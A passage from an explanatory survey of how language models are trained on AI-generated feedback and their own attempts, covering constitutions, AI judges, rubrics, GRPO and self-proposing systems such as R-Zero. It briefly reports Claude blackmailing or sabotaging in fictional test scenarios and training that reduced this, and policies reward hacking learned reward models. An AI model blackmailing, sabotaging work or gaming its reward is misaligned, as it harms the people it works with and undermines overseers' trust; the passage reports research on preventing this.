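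These graded labels worked much better than recording a plain win or loss. The researchers also let the feedback model reason in writing first, which improved its accuracy on test questions. But after reasoning, the model usually gave one answer a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0, so the researchers limited those labels to between 40% and 60%. In the preference formula, this caps the target difference at about 0.4, however certain the feedback model appears. Without the cap, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

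The method does without human labels only for harmlessness, though it is sometimes described as needing none at all. The reward model learned from 182,831 comparisons made by the feedback model and 135,296 (about 43% of the total) made by people, who judged helpfulness. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, all of the principles, and the worked examples that showed the model how to critique. The original helpful model had also learned from human preferences.

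Crowdworkers who talked with the models found the new one less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than an older one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But these workers had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, whereas the older model's labels came from a period when labelers tended to prefer evasive answers. Part of the gap may therefore come from the new instructions rather than from better judging.

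A practical advantage of written principles is that a developer can change the standard without collecting labels again. For example, when the new models were trained too long, they scolded users or told them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

### The constitution of 2026

The 16 principles were an ad hoc choice for research. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which gives reasons for most of its guidance and keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes cases. Anthropic says the constitution has final authority over any other training or instruction. Claude uses it to produce several kinds of training data: documents that explain the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers,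 which are the only kind that corresponds to the AI preferences of 2022.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the other kinds matter a great deal. The researchers, also at Anthropic, wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people or sabotaging work in fictional test scenarios. They first had Claude generate similar scenarios, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which a judge model found no misconduct. Training on these lowered the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by their preference model's scores worked even less well. When they instead prompted Claude to discuss its ethical reasons in the transcripts, and removed the prompt before training, the rate fell to about 3%.

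Anthropic got a better result from conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Claude drafted each answer, reviewed it next to the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote it. Training on the rewritten answers reduced misconduct to about 1%, compared with 19% without the final rewrite. So a model may learn much less from a judge that only selects acceptable answers than from a model that improves them. Anthropic was testing its own model in invented situations. But the advice data did not resemble the tests, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader automated assessment, so it had probably learned more than how to pass the tests.

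The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, before any training on conversations. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that several earlier Claude models gave feedback on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text. Askell wrote most of the document and people led the revisions, but the models helped to write the standard as well as apply it. Askell and colleagues want to know where Claude disagrees, and currently find out by asking the models. But agreement from a model that learned from an earlier constitution is weak evidence, since that training partly produced the agreement.

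Outsiders can study a smaller version of this process. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes applying hand-written constitutions for 11 personas to three openly available models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model trains first by DPO on pairs of answers, then on generated introspective text.

### AI judges compared with human judges

The best-known direct comparison is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), by Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google. They trained one policy on preferences from people and another on preferences from a large language model, then had human raters compare the results. In summarising, raters preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human feedback 73% of the time. Raters split evenly when they compared the two policies directly. In a dialogue task, they preferred the AI-feedback policy to the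 starting model 63% of the time and the human-feedback policy 64% of the time. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with 88% of its policy's answers rated harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback.

Summaries and short chats are fairly easy to judge, so the result may not hold for difficult reasoning. The team also tried leaving out the reward model and having the large model score every answer during reinforcement learning. This worked at least as well and is closer to what many developers do now.

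Cost explains much of what followed. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a human preference costs about $1 or more in 2026, sometimes over $10, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent. At those prices, the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons would cost over $180,000 to collect from people and under $2,000 from a model.

Human and AI judgements also tend to contain different kinds of error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers the rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. If nine people judge the same pair independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But if a model is wrong about a pair because it favors a certain style, asking it nine times gives the same wrong answer each time, and the policy learns that style.

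Later work has therefore tended to combine human and model labels, with people labelling the hard cases and models the rest. Large companies still pay for human data and regard it as a competitive advantage, even for comparisons where the two sources perform about equally in academic tests. No published study has settled the right balance across many kinds of task.

### A model that grades itself

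Lee and colleagues mostly used a judge much larger than the policy. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University, used the same model as both policy and judge. Yuan's team fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a few thousand human-written examples of answering and of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of five. DPO trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one, and the improved model repeated the process.

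The researchers measured how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. The figure was 9.9% after the initial fine-tuning, 15.4% after one round of training on the model's own grades, and 20.4% after a second. The model also became better at grading, as its agreement with human rankings of pairs rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Longer answers may explain part of the gain in wins, because judge models tend to favour them and the average answer grew from about 1,100 to 2,550 characters. The model improved little in mathematics, and it is unclear from only two rounds how long the improvement would last.

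*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from many of the same researchers, also had the model judge its own judgements and used the better ones to train its grading. The win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, corrected for length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. GPT-4 was still the judge in that measurement, so both studies show that a model can learn to give answers that another model prefers more often, which is not quite the same as becoming more useful. Since then, developers have mostly kept the self-grading and given the grader a firmer basis for its judgements.

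### Rubrics and written policies

A rubric gives a judge specific points to check when it might otherwise rely on general impressions to choose the better answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a rubric for judging answers to a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Five of its ten items are hard rules, such as including exactly five artefacts and choosing each from a different culture and period. The other five are broader principles, such as leaving out unnecessary detail.

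Simple arithmetic turns the checks into a reward. If a rubric has three items weighted 5, 3 and 1, and the judge finds that an answer meets the first and last, the answer scores 6 of 9 points, for a reward of 0.67. Such rewards extend reinforcement learning to questions that have no single correct answer, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the gains in scientific reasoning and factual accuracy as established.

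Since every prompt needs its own rubric, models usually write the rubrics. In one procedure for science questions, a model receives the question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 weighted items, with negative weights for common mistakes. People write the instructions for making rubrics, and a second model applies the finished rubric. Even if that model applies the rubric perfectly, it will ignore any important point the rubric leaves out.

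*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a training method that combines rubrics with self-grading. For open-ended requests, K2 writes several answers, and a copy of K2 acting as critic compares them in pairs. The critic uses a core rubric for qualities such as clarity, rules against known tricks, and rubrics that people wrote for particular kinds of request. One rule forbids opening an answer with praise for the user's question.

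Moonshot also kept training the critic on tasks with verifiable rewards, where a program can check which attempts succeeded. It intended that learning to recognise correct solutions would also make the critic better at judging essays. This gives the critic an outside check, which Yuan's model lacked, but the check on its essay judgements is only indirect, because judging mathematics well doesn't guarantee judging prose well. Moonshot warns in its report that the rubrics may favour confident answers even when the question is ambiguous.

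*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI gave its graders a written policy instead. A reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, receives a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy. It reasons about how the policy applies and then answers. A judge model that also has the policy filters the results, and the developers fine-tune on what remains. They remove the policy text from the prompt, so the trained model has to recall the policy by itself.

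During the reinforcement learning that follows, the judge again scores answers against the policy, but it can't see the reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning because rewarding it directly could teach the model to write thoughts that merely look good. People wrote the policy but none of the example answers for this training. In 2025 OpenAI reported also using deliberative alignment for gpt-oss, its openly released models.

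A principle in *Constitutional AI* was a sentence or two that guided a single comparison. The judge in deliberative alignment uses detailed rules for the category of request, and the model being trained learns to reason from the same rules. This makes the standard easier to inspect, but an ambiguous rule can mislead both models in the same way.

### Feedback that stays in words

All of these judges do or could give their judgements in words, but most training reduces each judgement to a number. Tayal and colleagues arrange methods by how much of the wording they keep. The scale runs from preferences, which record only which answer won, to training examples that contain the request, a critique of a first attempt and the corrected answer.

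Early work, such as the revision stage of *Constitutional AI*, used a critique to get a better answer and then discarded the critique. Later methods keep the critique in the training example, so the model can learn which kinds of criticism call for which kinds of change. Tayal and colleagues warn that the model may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong.

Another approach uses words to work out where an answer went astray. The company Cursor did this for its coding model Composer 2.5, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes in simplified form. The model first attempts a task. A judging pass then looks for common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one. The same model, now with the hint in view, assigns new probabilities to the tokens it had already written. Each token receives the signal

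A = log π(token | with hint) − log π(token | without hint).

In the earlier example, the model computed 17 × 4 as 58. Without help, it might give "58" a probability of 60%. After the hint "check the product of 17 and 4", this might fall to 3%, making the signal log(0.03/0.6), or about −3. The tokens for 17 × 20 = 340 hardly change in probability, so their signal is close to zero. A single reward of 0 for the whole attempt would have discouraged the correct step along with the wrong one.

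The method doesn't need a stronger model, because the model can act as its own teacher while it has the hint. The hint still has to be correct, and the model has to interpret it correctly. Cursor combined the method with other training signals, including whether the code was correct, so the training did not depend on hints alone.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Outsiders can see the proportions of these ingredients only when a developer publishes everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, did so for *Olmo 3* (2025), releasing the data, the code and the intermediate versions of its models. The table tracks Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before answering.

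| Stage | From people | From programs | From models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and the stages before fine-tuning | Web pages, scientific papers, code | Removal of duplicates and unsuitable text | Quality ratings of pages, some synthetic problems and solutions |
| Fine-tuning | Many of the prompts, including real users' requests | Checks on format and on some answers | The reasoning and answers, from models such as DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B |
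| Preference training with DPO | Many of the prompts | Filtering | Both answers in each pair, from a large and a small Qwen3 model |
| Reinforcement learning | Many of the problems and some reference answers | Comparison of mathematical answers, tests for code, checks that an answer follows instructions | Scores for open-ended chat, from a Qwen3 judge |

In Olmo 3's preference stage, the developers use an answer from Qwen3 32B as the preferred one and an answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, as the rejected one. No judge compares the answers, because the developers rely on the larger model being better on average. Further fine-tuning on the larger model's answers alone made Olmo 3 worse, while training on the contrast between the two models' answers improved it. The larger model's answers were no longer good enough to imitate, but Olmo 3 could still learn from how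 they differed from the smaller model's.

In reinforcement learning, programs supply the reward wherever they can check the result. The judge model, a Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, scores only general chat, sometimes against a reference answer. People directly influence this stage mainly through the prompts and the choice of what to test. They also influence it indirectly, because the Qwen and DeepSeek models had learned from human text and human preferences.

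### What closed laboratories keep back

Outsiders can't draw up such a table for the strongest commercial models. Anthropic has released its full constitution, but not the training data that Claude produced with it or the weight given to Claude's rankings relative to human preferences. OpenAI has explained how deliberative alignment works but hasn't released the graders or the examples that passed. Even Moonshot, which lets anyone download K2, has kept the training data private.

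Companies also rarely report how many human comparisons they buy, which cases they send to people, or how often people overrule a model's grade. Their published methods show that they regularly use model judgements, but not what share of the training signal comes from those judgements, or whether they are increasingly replacing human judgements or adding to them.

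## How can a model learn from its own attempts and its own problems?

Some problems have answers that a program can check, so training on them doesn't need a judge's opinion. A model can attempt such problems many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Early systems of this kind used questions and answers that people had collected. In later systems the model writes the questions, and in a few it also supplies the answers, which is much riskier.

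### STaR

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simple version of the loop. The researchers started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and a set of questions with known answers. Given about ten worked examples, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question. A program discarded every attempt with a wrong final answer. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the remaining attempts, had the new model try the questions again, and repeated this until accuracy stopped rising. They started each round of fine-tuning from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

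In this loop, the model can't learn from questions it never gets right. For those, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. One of their sample questions was where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. They then removed the hint from the training example, so it looked as if the model had found the answer unaided.

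On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J reached 72.5%. GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly scored 12.5 points lower, and a model thirty times its size scored 73.0%. In adding numbers of up to five digits, GPT-J started below 1% on two-digit sums and reached 89.5% overall after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a version trained without written reasoning.

The filter checks only the final answer. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess passes one time in five, and the bad reasoning that came with it enters the training data. Hints make this worse because a model can write a plausible justification for almost any answer it is given. Zelikman and colleagues assumed only that reasoning that reaches the right answer is better than reasoning that doesn't, which can be true on average even if many of the examples are poor.

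### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Unlike STaR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones. *LongZero* (2026) describes it as the standard way to train models to reason. The best-known account of it is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

For each question, the model writes a group of 16 attempts, and a program gives each attempt a reward. As in the earlier multiplication example, the update subtracts the group's average from each reward, but it also divides by the standard deviation. This gives attempt i the advantage

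A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a smaller group has eight attempts, where two are correct and earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct attempt gets only +0.38, and the one failure gets −2.65. A rare success therefore changes the model much more than a routine one.

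This method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), replaces the critic with the group's average. A critic is usually about as large as the policy and has to predict from a half-written answer whether the finished one will be right. DeepSeek also limited how far one batch could change an attempt's probability, and subtracted a small penalty for moving away from a reference model. Every 400 steps it replaced the reference with the latest policy, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without keeping it close to its starting point.

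DeepSeek first applied this method directly to a pretrained model, with no fine-tuning on example solutions, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was correct or the code passed its tests, and whether the reasoning was between the required markers. Over 10,400 steps, the model made more than 5 million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. The model also wrote longer answers and rechecked earlier steps more often, although it was not directly rewarded for either. Researchers still disagree about whether such training adds new ability or makes existing ability more reliable.

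DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released DeepSeek-R1, the company added fine-tuning on conversational examples, a reward for staying in one language, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts one of the fine-tuning sets at about 800,000 samples. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use led to reward hacking.

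These additions raised the AIME score only slightly, from 77.9% to 79.8%. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers an assistant's answers, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. Rewards for correct answers had made R1-Zero good at solving problems, but most of what makes an assistant pleasant to use came from other kinds of training.

### Models that write their own problems

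DeepSeek still needed a large collection of problems with answers or tests. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead had one model both propose the problems and solve them, and used Python as an outside check.

Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, the model might write a program that drops the first number in a list and doubles the rest, with [3, 1, 2] as the input. Python runs the program to get the output, [2, 4], so the model doesn't have to produce the right answer itself. The system rejects a program that crashes, uses a package on a list of risky ones, or gives different outputs when run twice.

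One such program can be used for three kinds of task. In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, [2, 4]. In abduction, it sees the program and the output and finds an input that produces that output. The list [7, 1, 2] is as correct as the original input, because Python checks the answer by running the program on it. In induction, the solver sees some input-output pairs and a short description, and writes a program that Python tests on further pairs.

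The proposer also needs a reward, since it could otherwise keep writing problems that teach nothing. Zhao and colleagues have the solver try each problem several times. If s is the share of successes, the proposer receives

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, chose a different curve for their proposer, which they call the Challenger:

1 − 2|p − ½|.

Here p is the share of the solver's answers that agree with its most common answer. For eight attempts, the two formulas give these rewards:

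| Successes (Absolute Zero) or agreeing answers (R-Zero), out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, main term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward for a problem that the solver gets right just once, although they write that it favours problems of moderate difficulty. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *GeoX* for questions about satellite images, and wrongly state that the reward peaks when the solver is right half the time.

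Rewarding rare successes is reasonable in Absolute Zero because the right answer is established by running Python, so even a single success is a correct answer. In R-Zero, an agreement rate of one in eight means that the solver gave eight different answers. The question may be very hard, but it may also be ambiguous or have no answer, so it makes sense to give it a small reward.

Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, from 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of programming and mathematics. The best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though Absolute Zero trained the model only on code. The programming average rose by 5 points.

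### Taking the answers from a vote

R-Zero also doesn't use Python. It starts with two copies of the same pretrained model, a Challenger and a Solver. In each round, the Challenger trains first, then writes 8,000 mathematics questions. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The system keeps only the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match the label, then trains the Solver to produce those labels.

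Suppose R-Zero's solver answers 17 × 24 ten times, giving 398 four times, the correct answer, 408, three times, and various other answers the remaining three times. R-Zero would record 398 as correct and train the solver to give it more often. It measures success by whether the solver's answers agree with each other, while Absolute Zero measures whether they are right.

The Challenger also loses reward for generating similar questions. If a quarter of the questions in a batch are close variants, each of them loses 0.25, so a question that would have earned 0.5 because two of eight answers agreed earns 0.25 instead. Without this penalty, the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 49.1 to 45.8.

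That model had started at 42.6. Huang and colleagues report 49.9 after three rounds in their main results, but their abstract gives a smaller gain that matches the 49.1. A solver that practised on questions from an untrained Challenger reached 45.0, so training the Challenger helped. Training on mathematics problems with human labels gave an average of about 50.6 on the same seven tests, only slightly better than the score after three rounds.

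The labels got worse as the questions became harder. Huang and colleagues checked the labels against reference answers from GPT-4o, which matched 79% of them after the first round and 63% after the third. With Google's Gemini as the reference, agreement dropped from 71% to 49% over the same rounds, and to 42% after a fourth, when the solver's test score also fell. Using a single model for both roles gave worse results, with only about a third of its labels right by the third round and its score peaking after the first.

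False labels may not fully explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse when about 71% of its labels were still correct, while the larger one kept improving until fewer than half were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were also losing variety by training on their own output.

They also ran Absolute Zero on the same 4-billion-parameter model, and it scored 46.4 in mathematics, 3.5 points lower than R-Zero. But R-Zero practised on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero on programs, so this doesn't show that a vote is a better check than Python. On tests of general reasoning, Absolute Zero did better than R-Zero with one of the four models they compared.

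Later systems have changed the Challenger's reward or added roles. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards it for questions on which several solvers disagree, instead of questions on which one solver is uncertain. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out that uncertainty shows how confused a solver is, but not whether a question would teach the solver to use a tool. *Dr. Zero* (2026) adapts the scheme to agents that search for information, because earlier versions often did poorly on open-ended factual questions. Image models usually need existing pictures to ask about, and *MM-Zero* (2026) avoids this by adding a third role, a coder that writes programs to draw the pictures.

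### Conjectures and proofs

Formal mathematics offers a much stricter check than a vote. In a language such as Lean, a small program checks each step of a proof and accepts the proof only if every step follows. A model can then pose itself a statement that nobody has proved and still learn reliably whether its proof is correct.

In *STP* (2025), Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma trained a model on its own proofs and conjectures. The model starts from a known theorem, writes a related conjecture, and tries several times to prove it. Accepted proofs become training examples for proving. Conjectures that the model proves at least once, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, become training examples for conjecturing. STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal problems. The previous best, 13.2%, came from repeated training on successful proofs without new conjectures.

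AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, gets most of its training problems from a language model that translated ordinary mathematical problems into millions of Lean statements. AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs of these statements, using a method like AlphaZero's. A mistranslated problem can still be useful practice, since Lean checks the proof of whatever statement results. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof also trains on millions of variants before settling on a proof. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it worked from problems that people had translated into Lean by hand. It solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, after days of computing. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored as many points as a silver medallist.

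Computer programs can have formal proofs too. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used Verus, a tool that checks whether a program in the language Rust meets a written specification for every permitted input. One model wrote specifications, and a solver with 3 billion parameters wrote programs and proofs for them. In each round, the researchers added the new specifications to the pool of specifications and retrained the solver on programs that Verus had accepted.

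Wilf and colleagues started with 274 specifications derived from problems written by people and tested the solver on two other sets. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved on the first attempt.

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus, which prompts a model with examples | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Repeated training on accepted programs, without new problems | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | 25.3 | 16.2 |

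The improvement of up to 9.6 times reported in the abstract comes from a different setting, in which the solver practised on the MBPP specifications themselves without seeing solutions. It scored 36.8%, compared with 3.8% for repeated training and 6.5% for AlphaVerus, so its score was 5.7 times that of the better baseline.

Checking the programs made a large difference. When Wilf and colleagues trained the solver on all its programs, including rejected ones, it scored 11.3% on MBPP, compared with 25.3% when it trained only on accepted ones. Retraining more often also helped. In a smaller experiment on the starting problems, writing 1,000 specifications in one batch led to a score of 21.0%, while writing them in five batches, with retraining in between, led to 42.3%.

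Verus is sound, meaning it never accepts a program that breaks its specification, but it is incomplete, meaning it sometimes rejects a correct one. The researchers therefore ignored rejected programs. GRPO would have treated them as failures and pushed the solver away from some correct programs.

A sound checker keeps false answers out of the training data, but it doesn't check whether a problem was worth solving. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In Lean, anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a conjecture about a number that is both even and odd has a valid proof, but a model learns nothing about numbers from it. A proposer can write an unlimited number of such correct exercises.

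Rewarding difficulty removes the easiest problems, but a hard problem can still be pointless, like multiplying two very long numbers by hand. Difficulty is also hard to control. Wilf and colleagues asked their proposer for easy, medium and hard problems, and showed it examples with the solver's success rates. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at the "easy" problems and 36% of attempts at the "hard" ones, and the groups overlapped a great deal in difficulty. Removing the difficulty labels lowered the average score by about 6%, while always showing the proposer the same examples lowered it by about 11%. Variety mattered more than difficulty here, but neither guarantees that a problem is interesting.

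### Training the checker beside the solver

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check, and a correct final answer doesn't guarantee a sound argument. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier model to predict the grades experts had given a set of proofs and to describe the faults. A second model checked whether those faults were real, because a verifier can give the right grade while inventing a mistake. The verifier's grades then trained a proof writer, which was also rewarded for assessing its own proofs honestly. As the writer improved, its proofs became harder to grade, so DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each one to produce new labels without experts. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems.

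Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, replaced the expert grades with reference solutions. A model that can't find the mistake in a plausible attempt often can when it sees a correct solution too. Their verifier first writes feedback without the reference. As with the hints in Cursor's training, the same model then assigns new probabilities to that feedback while seeing the reference. Training moves the verifier's original probabilities towards the new ones, so that it can later work without the reference.

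Wu and Raghunathan tested the trained verifier on mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than a fifth of the time. After 20 rounds of feedback and revision, Qwen3-8B solved 27.4% of them with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On a set of very hard science questions, the figures were 21.0% and 2.1%. They also had a second model check the verifier's feedback, as DeepSeek had done, and found little effect. But they used GPT-5.2 because they didn't have DeepSeek's model, so the test provides little evidence about DeepSeek's method.

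They then trained the solver with the verifier's feedback, still rewarding it for correct final answers. The solver had already stopped improving under ordinary verifiable rewards, but training with feedback raised its success rate on the first attempt, before any feedback, from 36.7% to 47.7%. Most of this improvement also appeared when the solver gave itself feedback, so practice in correcting mistakes probably matters as well as the quality of the feedback.

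Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained a model's solving and checking skills separately. One copy of the model solved problems, a program marked each solution against a known answer, and the copy was rewarded only for predicting the mark. They trained a second copy in the usual way, only to solve problems.

The checking-only models solved about as many problems as the others. The two 7-billion-parameter models averaged 38.4% and 38.9% on six mathematics tests, and the one trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to check improves solving, but that learning to solve does not improve checking. Their results support the second claim less consistently. When the models judged another model's solutions, training to solve hardly changed the smallest model's accuracy and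 lowered the middle one's by 4.6 points, but it raised the largest one's by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to check.

### What "zero data" leaves out

The developers of several of these systems advertise that they use no data, meaning no collected questions and answers for this stage of training. All of the systems start from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. DeepSeek's base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books, including a great deal of mathematics and code, and some answers that OpenAI's models had written and other people had posted online. DeepSeek credits this material with the model's ability to produce plausible attempts. The gain also depends on the starting model. Absolute Zero added 13.2 points to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model but only 3.2 to an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

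People also decide what counts as a problem. Zhao and colleagues chose the three task types and supplied one seed program, which simply returns its input, though they say the model could have started without it. The Challenger in R-Zero is told to write competition problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. GeoX needed more help, so Ahn and colleagues gave it the images, a library of geometric functions, a template for the first questions, and a separate model that finds objects in pictures. If that model misses a building, the program still runs correctly but returns the wrong count, which is then used as the correct answer in training.

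People built Python, Lean and Verus long before anyone used them for this kind of training. R-Zero has no outside check on its answers, but people still chose the voting rule and the range of agreement that a question must fall into. They also supplied the benchmarks with known answers that showed the solver getting worse in the fourth round, which the votes alone could not have revealed.

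## Where does the improvement come from if no person supplies the answers?

A model that trains only on its own output seems to receive no new information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from this puzzle. According to the data-processing inequality in information theory, no calculation on a set of data can reveal more about the world than the data already contained. If nothing in a model's training text gives the height of a certain bridge, the model can't find it out by answering the question a thousand times and studying its answers. Yet Absolute Zero improved without collected answers, and R-Zero improved for three rounds without even a program to check its answers.

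The inequality doesn't rule this out, because many tasks need no new information. The question "What is 17 × 24?" already determines its answer. If a model gets it right 40% of the time, computation can provide the more reliable method it needs. AlphaZero's search is the clearest example. A model may also have knowledge that it rarely expresses. If it gives the right answer in one attempt out of ten, training can make that its usual answer.

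An outside check adds surprisingly little information. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so the verdicts on all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's attempts came to less than a megabyte, compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens of its pretraining. So few bits seem unlikely to teach mathematics from scratch, but they can select among things the model can already do.

### What filtering adds

Suppose 30% of a model's attempts are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it keeps 27 right and 14 wrong, so about 66% of the kept attempts are right. If the checker instead accepts 90% of both, it keeps 27 right and 63 wrong, so the share is still 30%. The trainer has only discarded a tenth of the data.

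In general, if a share p of the attempts is right, and the checker accepts a share a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones, the share of right attempts after filtering is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Filtering multiplies the ratio of right to wrong attempts by a/b, where a is the share of right attempts the checker accepts and b is the share of wrong attempts it accepts. If the checker accepts 90% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones, the ratio improves by a factor of 4.5. A much stricter checker that accepts 9% of right attempts and 2% of wrong ones improves the ratio by the same factor, but leaves only a tenth as much data. No checker helps if the model never produces a right attempt.

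A second round may add nothing. If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it will again accept every answer the model has learned to reproduce from the first round, including the wrong ones. Further improvement then has to come from new problems, a better checker or a model that generalises beyond the answers it was trained on.

### The gap between generating and checking

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the gain from filtering the "generation-verification gap". It is the accuracy of the reweighted or filtered attempts minus the accuracy of all attempts, or 36 points in the example above. Dividing this by the room left for improvement, here 70 points, gives a relative gap of 51%. Song and colleagues measure the gap before any retraining, because fine-tuning can raise a score for unrelated reasons. Two of their models improved by more than the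 filter could explain because they had learned to put the answer in the required format.

The researchers drew 128 answers to each question from base models of several families and had a model judge each answer once. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing under nearly every judging method. With the more stable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. The gap was wider with a larger checker and narrower with a better generator, because the better generator's mistakes were harder to spot.

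A model that can't check its own answers gains nothing from filtering them, even when the task is easy to check in principle. Anyone can check a finished sudoku grid by looking for repeated numbers. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of small 4 × 4 puzzles, and filtering by its own judgements raised this to 25.8%. But the Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing. Song and colleagues suspect this is because their pretraining data contained plenty of checked mathematics but very little checked sudoku.

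Filtering made almost no difference to accuracy on factual questions at any model size. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and filtering changed this by less than a percentage point. Recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that doesn't know a fact can't reliably filter out wrong answers about it.

When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of filtering and retraining, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds for models of both 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Combining methods of judging answers helped somewhat. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three methods used alone gained 2.1 to 2.5 points each, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gained 3.7 points. This makes sense if the methods miss different mistakes.

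### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues propose that hidden knowledge might lie in the complete answer to which a language model gives the highest probability. The model can miss this answer because it writes one token at a time. For example, a model might begin an answer with "Let" 60% of the time and "First" 40% of the time. After "Let" it has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After "First" it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that one answer has a probability of 36%. A program that always takes the most likely next token picks "Let" and ends up with a 6% answer. Finding the most probable complete answer is very hard in the worst case, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, so in this respect the model is better at checking answers than generating them.

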